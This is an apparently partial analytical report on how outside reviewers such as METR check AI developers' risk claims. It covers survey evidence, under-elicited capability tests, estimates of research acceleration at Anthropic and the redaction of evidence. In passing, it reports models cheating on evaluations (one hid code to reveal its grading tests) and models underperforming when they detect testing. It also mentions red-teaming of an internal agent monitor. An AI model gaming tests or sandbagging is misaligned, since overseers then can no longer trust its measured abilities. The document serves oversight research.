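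The survey's wording may also have lowered the answers. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and staff read at the start that their answers would be one of the main inputs for ruling in or out ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stronger safeguards. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, so employees who read that label knew what the company expected before they answered.

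METR could examine the wording only because Anthropic had sent it the list of questions. A reader of the public report could have found the five higher answers in the system card, but could not have seen the label on the table. Reviewers of a survey result should therefore ask for the questionnaire first.

METR considered the small sample a minor issue. Suppose the 16 people had been a random sample of Anthropic's researchers and all of them had sincerely answered no. The share of all researchers who would have said yes could still have been as high as

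$$1-0.05^{1/16}\approx 17\%$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. A larger survey would narrow that range, but it would still only measure what staff believe. It wouldn't help if most of them were wrong in the same direction.

### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

METR's own research gave it reason to doubt such estimates. In a randomised trial it published in July 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took longer on average when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them faster.

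The trial used the tools of early 2025, so it can't show how much current models help. It is still a useful warning about surveys, because skilled people judging work they had just finished got even the direction of the effect wrong. Participants in Anthropic's survey had a harder task, which was to forecast what a model could do with better tools. METR was especially sceptical that people could judge the upper limit of a model they hadn't used for long. It recommended that Anthropic report what access participants had to the model, and for how long.

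More recent self-reports from Anthropic have a different problem. In informal Slack polls and interviews, staff using the company's strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the responses as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because one person's gain in productivity isn't the same as a faster company.

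METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. That could be right even if staff were 12 times as productive. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 52% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about 1.9 times as fast. But nobody outside the company has shown that the work divides up like this, and staff could also be overestimating their gains. A regulator who sees "12 times as productive" in a risk report shouldn't read it as an estimate of how fast the company is progressing.

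### Agreeing for other reasons

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion mainly because of evidence from outside the report. METR had measured Opus 4.6 on its own tasks, and after months of public use there was no credible report of the model substantially automating any dangerous field of science. Anthropic's private answers, which included scores on a capabilities index and examples of the model's mistakes, helped somewhat, but METR didn't consider them enough on their own.

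Without the outside evidence, METR would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have graded some issues as critical if Anthropic hadn't supplied enough. With only the original report to rely on, METR would likely have disagreed with the conclusion.

Reviewers can draw on months of public experience in this way only if the model has been released. If only the developer's staff use it, reviewers depend much more on what the developer provides. Reviews of AI research ability will often face this problem, since developers can use their strongest models internally long before they release them.

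METR therefore recommended that Anthropic track measures that might show a change earlier, such as algorithmic efficiency (how much computing a given level of performance requires) and research spending.

### The public and private versions of the August report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, and its best task-based tests had saturated.

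This time the argument depended on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company's threshold is a doubling of the pace. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. Anthropic wrote in the public report that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

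METR reviewed this section too, and published the result on 5 November. It had much more information than in May because it was also investigating the pace of research inside the company. Anthropic gave it a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data, so METR could compare what the company had told the public with what it had written internally.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. He also reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, using figures from the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less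 than two".

Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, so it wasn't simply false. But if an estimate of 1.97 is off by up to 5% in either direction, the true value could be anywhere from 1.87 to 2.07. Readers of the public report couldn't have known that such a small error would be enough to reach the threshold. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

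METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, even if they had plausibly crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, concluded from her colleagues' investigation and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration," according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

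Sam McCandlish responded for Anthropic on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to determine. His statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, doesn't address the finding that the August report had understated the acceleration. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including an account of its status under its safety policy. Five days later, the company said in its amended prospectus that it had met the threshold.

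Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from fully retracing the reasoning in METR's wider investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But outsiders did learn that the public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed on an important point, which a reviewer who had received only the public version could not have told them.

### A developer that wanted to mislead the reviewer

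Reviews vary greatly in how much evidence they draw on, even when they cover the same report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. A review like this can expose a weak argument, but it can't reveal that the developer misreported the data.

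Access to more documents helps reviewers, but the developer still chooses most of them. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its review practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". It expected verification to become more important over time.

A developer that wanted its 41% result to pass review could omit the runs that scored 47% and 52% from the files it shared, answer written questions narrowly, and prepare its staff for interviews. If the remaining evidence was clear and supported the argument, the reviewer could honestly grade both the evidence and the argument as sufficient. To catch the omission, the reviewer would need something the developer hadn't selected, such as the computing logs, an employee willing to talk, or the reviewer's own test of the model.

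## Checking whether the model was tested at full strength

A reviewer could see every run behind the 41%, find no grading errors and still be misled if the developer tested the model weakly. Elicitation is everything testers do to get a model's best performance. Under-elicitation means testing a model below its full strength, by accident or on purpose, so the score understates its ability.

What counts as full strength depends on who would use the model. A test for misuse might assume an attacker with limited money and skill. For AI research, the user is the developer, which can give the model its best tools, a lot of computing power and further training. A test that allows much less doesn't measure what the model could do for the developer.

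### What can weaken a test

Seven things commonly hold a score down:

- The scaffold is poor. This is the software around the model that lets it run commands, use tools and keep track of its work.
- The budget is too small. Testers cap the time or the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the model runs out before it finishes.
- The model gets one attempt, although staff would simply try again.
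- The developer tests an early checkpoint. The first checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested completed one of its two simulated network attacks, and a later one completed both.
- The model refuses some of the tasks.
- Nobody has fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it a little further, for this kind of task.
- The test environment is broken, so that even a perfect answer fails.

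### One attempt or eight

Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of single attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.2)^8\approx 0.83$$

A developer could truthfully report either 20% or 83%. But the 83% figure is only useful if someone can pick the right answer out of the eight.

Attempts are often not independent, because a model that misunderstands a task tends to misunderstand it again. A 20% average across a suite can also hide large differences between tasks. If the model has a 40% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest, eight attempts at each task will solve only about 49% of the suite. If it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others, eight attempts will still solve only 20%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) builds such differences and correlated errors into its predictions for this reason.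 A reviewer needs the result of every attempt on every task to know which case applies.

Picking the right answer can be just as hard. Say a model solves a task on 20% of attempts, and the company uses the first solution that a checking program accepts. If the program accepts every correct solution but also 10% of wrong ones, eight attempts yield a correct solution 66% of the time, compared with 83% for a perfect checker. Even unlimited attempts can't raise that above 71%, because a wrong answer sometimes passes before a right one appears. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that any imperfect checker imposes such a ceiling, whatever the budget.

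*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found the same gap in practice. With 10,000 tries per problem, a small model answered 98% of a set of maths problems correctly at least once. Majority vote and scoring by another model, two common ways of choosing among the answers, often failed to pick a correct one.

For AI research, the value of extra attempts depends on the task. A company can time eight versions of a training program, run the correctness checks and keep the fastest one that passes, so an eight-attempt score is realistic. Someone would have to judge eight suggestions about what to research next, because no such check exists for them, so the single-attempt score is closer to what the model contributes.

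### Ask for the score at several budgets

The easiest test for a reviewer is to ask for the score at two or more token budgets and see whether it is still rising at the largest. If it is, the reported score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight cap cuts off the hardest ones first. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the length of cyberattack task that leading models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14.

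The gains vary greatly between tests. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models well past the budgets that published results normally use:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
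| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on 12 tasks and varied widely between models. The gains in software engineering were small partly because the budgets were already large.

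McFadyen and colleagues also measured how fast each score was still climbing at the cap. If $y(B)$ is the score with budget $B$, the gain per tenfold increase is

$$g=\frac{y(B)-y(B/2)}{\log_{10}2}$$

They treated anything below 1 point as nearly flat. Suppose the 41% model solved 49 tasks with 10 million tokens per task and 45 with 5 million. Then $g$ is about 11 points, which is far from flat. If each further doubling of tokens added another four tasks, the model would reach the 50% threshold at about 67 million tokens per task.

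That projection is rough, because a result from four tasks could be luck and the gains may shrink as the budget grows. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to success on its cyber tasks. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but that each tenfold increase eventually helped less. Still, a developer that runs tens of thousands of agents at once could probably afford 67 million tokens for a task that would take a researcher days, so the reviewer should ask it to run the test.

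A flat curve is more reassuring, though a time limit or a cap on steps can also flatten it. There is some evidence of a real limit to how much extra tokens help in AI research. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tracked agents trying to improve other models by training them further. On the hardest benchmark, about 14 million more tokens yielded one extra solved problem, which is within the noise. The agents spent the tokens refining their initial strategy. Kirgis and colleagues' research agents had also committed to a method early.

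### Read failed runs and sort the causes

The next step is to read a random sample of the failures and record why each one happened. The model may have lacked the ability, but it may also have refused, run out of tokens, hit a broken tool or given a correct answer that the grader rejected. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends letting a person help an agent past obstacles like these when the aim is to find the upper limit of its ability.

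METR did this kind of reading when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 and measured a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success. It did so again for a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found that some tasks were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. METR reports that excluding seven problem tasks raised the successor's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, or about 28%. GPT-5's rose by the same proportion.

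METR's conclusion still held because it was looking for AI that made researchers more than ten times as fast, and it judged that modest improvements on either model were unlikely to lead to that. When a result is close to its threshold, a modest improvement could push it past. For example, a 28% relative increase would raise the 41% to 52%.

METR called its procedure "highly biased" because it had looked for broken tasks only among the failures. A reviewer also shouldn't assume that the model would have solved every task it failed for reasons unrelated to ability. Suppose 5 of 20 sampled failures had such causes, which suggests about 18 among all 71 failures. If the model would have solved half of those in a fair test, its score would be 48%.

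### Rerun some tasks with an outside team's setup

A developer may not have the best scaffold for its own model. METR normally uses two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct (a simple loop of acting and looking at the result) and Triframe (which generates several actions and picks the best). Critics suspected developers' own coding products would do better. METR (2026) tested this on a larger set of tasks by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex.

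Neither Claude Code nor Codex made a significant difference. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code barely changed its preliminary result. METR also rescored some correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

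In the earlier test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Codex had done much worse than METR's scaffold, with a horizon of under an hour, although the comparison wasn't exact. Companies build these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though no user was there. So a developer could in good faith run its internal suite with its own flagship product and still get a low score.

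These results make it less likely that METR's published horizons are far too low because of its scaffolds. They provide little evidence about a private suite, where the developer chose the scaffold and nobody has tried another. An outside team could rerun 20 or 30 randomly chosen tasks with its own setup, working inside the developer's systems if the tasks are too sensitive to share.

### Compare the score with daily use

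If staff routinely give the model the kind of work it supposedly fails at, the test was probably too weak. METR (2026) tried a low-effort way to measure daily use, based on 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven of its own technical staff in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold.

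That range is too wide to show whether 41% should be 50%. The method also depends on the judge's guess about work that nobody did without AI, and staff choose which tasks to give the model. The session records are still useful, because a reviewer could pick ten sessions that resemble failed tasks in the suite and check whether the model succeeded and how much a person had to help.

METR has generally found that agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. A model that did clearly better in daily use than on the developer's private suite would be an exception, and the developer should have to explain it.

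### Ask for a test after light fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes more work than the other checks, and usually only the developer can do it. The best-documented case is gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download and modify. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible before releasing it. OpenAI trained one version to stop refusing requests, and further versions on biology and on cyberattacks.

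The gains in biology were large. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of 20%. Much of the improvement came from removing refusals and from better use of a web browser.

Fine-tuning hardly helped with cyberattacks. The original model never refused those tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Several other methods added no more than four points each. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the hardest set.

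They did not fine-tune the model for AI research because they considered it far from OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement and thought a little extra training was unlikely to change that. The cyber result partly supports this judgement, since AI research also depends on general skill at long tasks. But the judgement was about one model in 2025, and it would be a weak reason to skip the test for a model scoring 41% against a threshold of 50%.

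METR reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, under a confidentiality agreement. It worked from a draft paper, a description of the training data and records of test runs by another fine-tuned model. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent:

| Urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Recheck ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols | Fixed faults that had inflated scores and reran all models |
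| Train on material closer to that test | Added protocols with deliberate errors |
| Show how scores change with computing used during the test | Published this for one evaluation |
| State the assumed attacker's computing power, skills and data | Set out these assumptions |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only not to refuse |
| Give clear criteria for "High" capability | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but published no criteria |

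OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine of the 17. METR counted eight and considered the last item in the table partly addressed. When METR raised that item again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but didn't share them or explain how it had set them.

The review led OpenAI to run better experiments with modest effort, since the company had asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. But outsiders still couldn't tell what result would have counted as dangerous, and a reviewer of methods can't fix that.

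A developer that fine-tunes a model for AI research should keep the scored tasks out of the training data, as OpenAI did with its hardest cyber tasks. Otherwise the model may just learn the answers.

### Decide how to count cheating

A strong test can still produce a misleading number if the scoring rules are poor. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often in METR's tests than any public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. METR calculated its time horizon in three ways:

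| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

None of these estimates is clearly right, because a model that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR relied on other evidence to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement.

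Scoring a few runs differently can change the result a lot. METR confirmed cheating in 14 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 385 runs, and counting those 14 as failures cut the model's time horizon by about an hour.

Suppose the model that scored 41% had passed eight more tasks by cheating, and the developer counted those as failures. The score would be 44% if the developer left those tasks out and 47.5% if it counted them as passes. The reviewer should ask for all three figures, then ask the developer to rerun the eight tasks with the loopholes closed.

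### Neglect or intent

A developer can under-elicit a model without meaning to. AISI found that newer models gain more from large token budgets than older ones did. Among models from the past year, progress on its cyber tasks looked about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A developer that runs the same test in the same way every year will therefore tend to understate each new model's ability by more. A model may also underperform without being told to when it detects that it is being tested.

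Weak testing is more likely to be deliberate if it is selective. For example, a developer might allow 50 million tokens on the benchmarks it advertises but only 5 million on the suite tied to its capability threshold. Other signs of intent would be dropping a scaffold soon after it produced a high score, or ignoring staff who warned that the token budget was too small. Reviewers could find such evidence in computing logs and internal messages, but usually not in test results.

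Whether a developer weakened a test through carelessness or dishonesty hardly matters for deciding on safeguards. A model that could score 55% is equally capable either way, and the remedy is a better test. Intent matters afterwards, because California's law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and because outsiders have reason to doubt a developer's other results if it weakened one test on purpose.

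Written assurances like those METR obtained for GPT-5 can help. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. If such a statement later proved false, the developer would find it much harder to blame an oversight.

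## Investigating research acceleration from inside the company

A model can score well on a full-strength test without speeding up its developer's research, and it can speed up the research in ways that no test measures, so an outsider has to study the company itself to find out how fast the research is going. METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November.

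METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would stop further acceleration. A large acceleration would have been surprising, and METR explains why in a passage that uncutnews reposted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Research tends to have diminishing returns, so each advance takes more effort than the last. Progress in AI has also depended on ever more computing power. To go much faster, a company would probably have to increase its other inputs by a remarkable amount.

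METR nevertheless concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, though Anthropic's redactions let outsiders check only part of the reasoning.

### What METR could see

The blogger thezvi quotes METR's summary of the data it received, which goes far beyond test scores:

- results of unreleased models on internal benchmarks, with sample tasks, rubric answers and the amount agents spent on those tasks
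- measures of how efficiently Anthropic used algorithms, data and computing power, going back over time
- the computing power used for training in many areas
- the number of staff, and which of them had contributed to progress
- the amount of code written, and spending on running AI agents
- surveys in which staff estimated how much AI helped them
- internal documents about research contributions that AI had made autonomously
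- about 15 interviews with key staff.

An investigator can compare these records with each other, which a reader of a system card can't do. If staff claimed that AI had transformed their work but spending on AI agents was flat, the claim would look doubtful. If progress sped up just after the company had doubled its research staff, hiring might explain the speedup.

Anthropic provided most of what METR asked for, but in a few cases it withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive. The interviews covered a wide range of topics agreed in advance, but not the most sensitive ones.

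Two Anthropic researchers met with METR frequently, collected data for it and did some of the analysis. METR believes nobody knows more than they do about measuring the acceleration. Their help probably made it possible to finish in 11 weeks, but it also meant METR relied on Anthropic employees for some of its evidence about the company.

With similar access, an evaluator could use the sample tasks to check whether the suite resembled real research, and the spending figures to check whether the agents that scored 41% had too small a budget. But the evaluator couldn't recompute the score without the remaining tasks and answers.

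### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR's clearest number comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own capabilities index. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a public Anthropic model, gave a lower figure of 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

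The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 looks small, but a small change in an average can hide a large change at the end. Suppose that the 1.7 covered the first nine months after October 2025 and the 1.9 covered all twelve. Progress in the last three months would then have been

$$\frac{12\times1.9-9\times1.7}{3}=2.5$$

times as fast as the old pace. I have assumed those periods only to show the arithmetic, and one unusually strong model could produce the same jump. METR's 95% interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, also includes 1.7, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

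Anyone repeating the calculation with unreleased models should also date every model in the same way, because mixing release dates with training dates can make progress seem to accelerate when it hasn't. Suppose a company gains 10 points in the twelve months between two releases. If an investigator dates the older model by its release but the newer one by the end of its training, two months before release, the gain seems to take ten months, and the apparent rate rises from 10 points a year to 12.

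METR's overall judgement draws on more than the index, and its range is wider:

| Question | METR's answer | How sure METR was |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are Anthropic's scores on its index rising? | 1.9 times the pace before October 2025 | 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| How fast are its models improving on well-specified tasks? | About twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
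| Did faster growth in training compute cause the acceleration? | No | Confident |
| Did AI cause it? | Mostly, perhaps about 80% | Very uncertain |
| Will a bottleneck prevent further progress in the next 12 months? | METR saw no evidence of a significant one | Not confident |

The range in the second row is understandably wider than the interval in the first, because a statistical interval allows for scatter in the scores but not for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. The METR staff on the project also disagreed among themselves. Most came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled, but they were less sure what this meant for broader tasks with vaguer goals.

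### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's access allowed it to rule out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration, which outsiders can't do from public scores. Training compute has grown for years, and it contributes to progress even when progress isn't accelerating. If it had tripled every year both before and after October 2025, it would have added about as much to the old rate of progress as to the new one, so it couldn't explain the difference.

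Larger research teams, more computing power for experiments and ideas from elsewhere could also have contributed to the acceleration. METR judged that AI probably accounts for most of the present acceleration, and Infobae reports METR's estimate as about 80%. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, before AI's contribution grew.

An acceleration of 1.9 therefore doesn't mean that AI has made progress 1.9 times as fast. The pace has risen by 0.9 of its old value. If AI accounts for 80% of that rise, other causes account for the remaining 0.18, and without AI the company would be going 1.18 times as fast as before. AI then multiplies the pace by

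$$\frac{1.9}{1.18}\approx1.6$$

The same calculation gives about 1.4 at the bottom of the statistical interval and 2.1 at the top. If AI accounted for only half the rise, the central figure would be about 1.3. METR thought the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace, which is near the top of this range. The difference would matter for any capability threshold that counts only AI's contribution.

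Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than by doing fully autonomous work. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

### Staff estimates and code counts

METR gave very little weight to the 12-fold productivity gain that staff reported. The 16 developers in its own 2025 trial believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with it, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

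The wording of the question can also inflate an honest answer. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, and distinguished this from how much longer the same tasks would have taken without it. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would otherwise have taken 16. The speedup is 16-fold, but if the chart was only a convenience that nobody would have spent two days on, it added little value. A company with many such cases could report huge gains in speed while its models improved only somewhat faster.

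Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions but creates other problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that a line of code was as useful and concise as before.

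A simple model from economics shows how that kind of inference works. If coding makes up a share $a$ of research and code output rises by a factor $c$, total output rises by $c^a$. With a share of one third, 8 times as much code gives

$$8^{1/3}=2$$

If AI-written code took twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code would be only fourfold, and total output would rise by a factor of about 1.6. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own and notes that others at METR disagree. He says that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

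Even if Kwa is right, Anthropic's models aren't necessarily improving twice as fast, because a researcher with twice as many ideas may just have more of them waiting for computing power. His estimate is compatible with METR's, but also with a considerably smaller acceleration.

### Whether the pace could rise further

METR looked for limits on algorithmic progress, computing power for training and experiments, and data. It saw no evidence that any of these would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. If AI already causes most of the acceleration and nothing limits it, better models could speed up research even more. METR called this a significant risk.

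This is the least certain of METR's main findings. METR revised its understanding of the bottlenecks several times as Anthropic supplied more detailed information, so more data might have changed it again. The four limits also don't include the time people need to review AI's work, which Anthropic has described as a bottleneck among its own staff.

thezvi drew a stronger conclusion, that there are "no clear bottlenecks in the way" and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's evidence doesn't support that much confidence. It didn't find a bottleneck, but it also warned that it might be missing important ones. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the various bottlenecks, so nobody outside can judge how hard they would have been to spot.

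### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

Anthropic made extensive use of its right to redact, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative, along with METR's detailed description of the data. It described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's public version includes a table of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

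Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which is much better than not knowing. But they still can't weigh the missing evidence or combine it with what they know from elsewhere. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

thezvi took METR to be implying that the hidden case for acceleration was stronger than the published one. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. An outsider shouldn't assume that the full report would settle the matter.

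METR's judgement deserves some weight. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for this work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It also reached a conclusion its team hadn't expected. But METR depends on developers for access to their models and the tokens to run them, and it will want to be invited back.

### Anthropic's defence

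Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded to METR, wrote that the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. He said in his statement in ETV Bharat that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". He called the redactions a trade-off and said Anthropic was still assessing it.

His argument that the details would help rivals go faster is strong for some of the evidence, such as a description of a new training method, which would help a rival copy it. The argument is weaker for broad quantities, such as how much spending on AI agents has grown or how METR divided the acceleration between AI and other causes. Disclosing them would help rivals much less, and would help outsiders judge the 80% estimate.

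The analysis McCandlish promised from Anthropic is useful for checking METR's work to the extent that it releases evidence METR had to leave out. Another estimate from the same hidden data would mostly show whether Anthropic agreed with METR.

### Reasons the figure could be wrong

METR listed ways it might have overstated the acceleration. It may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. The AECI focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, where progress may be faster than in other work. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If a more typical baseline were 25% higher, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

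METR may also have understated the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, which an average over the whole year would partly hide. Automating more research could speed up progress again. The index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

Outside evidence can help with the baseline. Epoch AI's scores for Anthropic's public models suggest an acceleration of about 1.4, which makes it harder to dismiss the whole effect as a product of Anthropic's index. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, argued that the acceleration appears only when the internal models are included. The public scores do show some acceleration, but most of it depends on a single model, so he is right that much of the evidence comes from the internal results.

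According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a lower speed-up this year, of only 1.15 to 1.3. Anthropic had already estimated at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, so thezvi was surprised that others found METR's result surprising. But METR's assessment gave outsiders a reason to believe Anthropic's estimate that didn't rest entirely on the company's word.

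### The case for opening the evidence

Before the assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in her own name, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) against relying on opaque judgement. She pointed out that companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. The field has no settled methods for measuring that risk. If the evidence stays hidden, other researchers can't find the flaws in a method or develop a better one.

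The argument applies well to the 80% estimate. There is no standard way to divide the acceleration between AI and other causes, so two competent teams could look at the same records and divide it quite differently. With the data hidden, a reader can't tell how much of the estimate comes from the evidence and how much from METR's choices.

Others could check the full report even if Anthropic doesn't publish it. thezvi suggested that Congress should see it, and backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. The 100-page version already exists, so this would take Anthropic little extra work. A second evaluator could also read it under the same confidentiality terms and state publicly whether it agreed with METR. Neither option would let the public examine the evidence, but readers would no longer depend on a single organisation.

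### METR's proposal for other developers

In October 2026, before it published the Anthropic assessment, METR proposed that developers work with it to answer a set of questions about the risk of losing control of AI. The proposal has a part on each of these subjects:

- **Alignment.** What do a developer's internal incidents show about its models' behaviour, and could training be hiding evidence of something worse?
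- **Control.** Could AI agents inside the company do serious harm without anyone catching them?
- **Research acceleration.** How much is automation speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company?

METR has already tried some of this work. For the question about control, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. The trial for research acceleration was the Anthropic assessment, which METR used to update its answers to the questions in the proposal.

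The case for looking inside companies is getting stronger because public models are becoming harder to test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) make this point about the abilities most relevant to AI research in METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Repeating the assessment at other companies would be slow. If one team spent 11 weeks at each of four companies, its finding about the first would be 33 weeks old when it finished the fourth. If progress were twice as fast as before, those 33 weeks would bring as much of it as about 15 months did at the old pace. Several teams could work in parallel, but METR has had trouble hiring enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Money seems to be less of a problem, since METR announced in August that it had raised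 about \$71 million in commitments in six months.

The results would also be hard to compare across companies. Anthropic's 1.9 depends on its own index and on its pace before October 2025. A company that had progressed faster before then could be moving as fast as Anthropic today and still report a much lower acceleration. Evaluators should therefore publish each company's current rate as well as the ratio, and put unreleased models on a common scale such as Epoch's. Companies may resist this because it would show which company was ahead.

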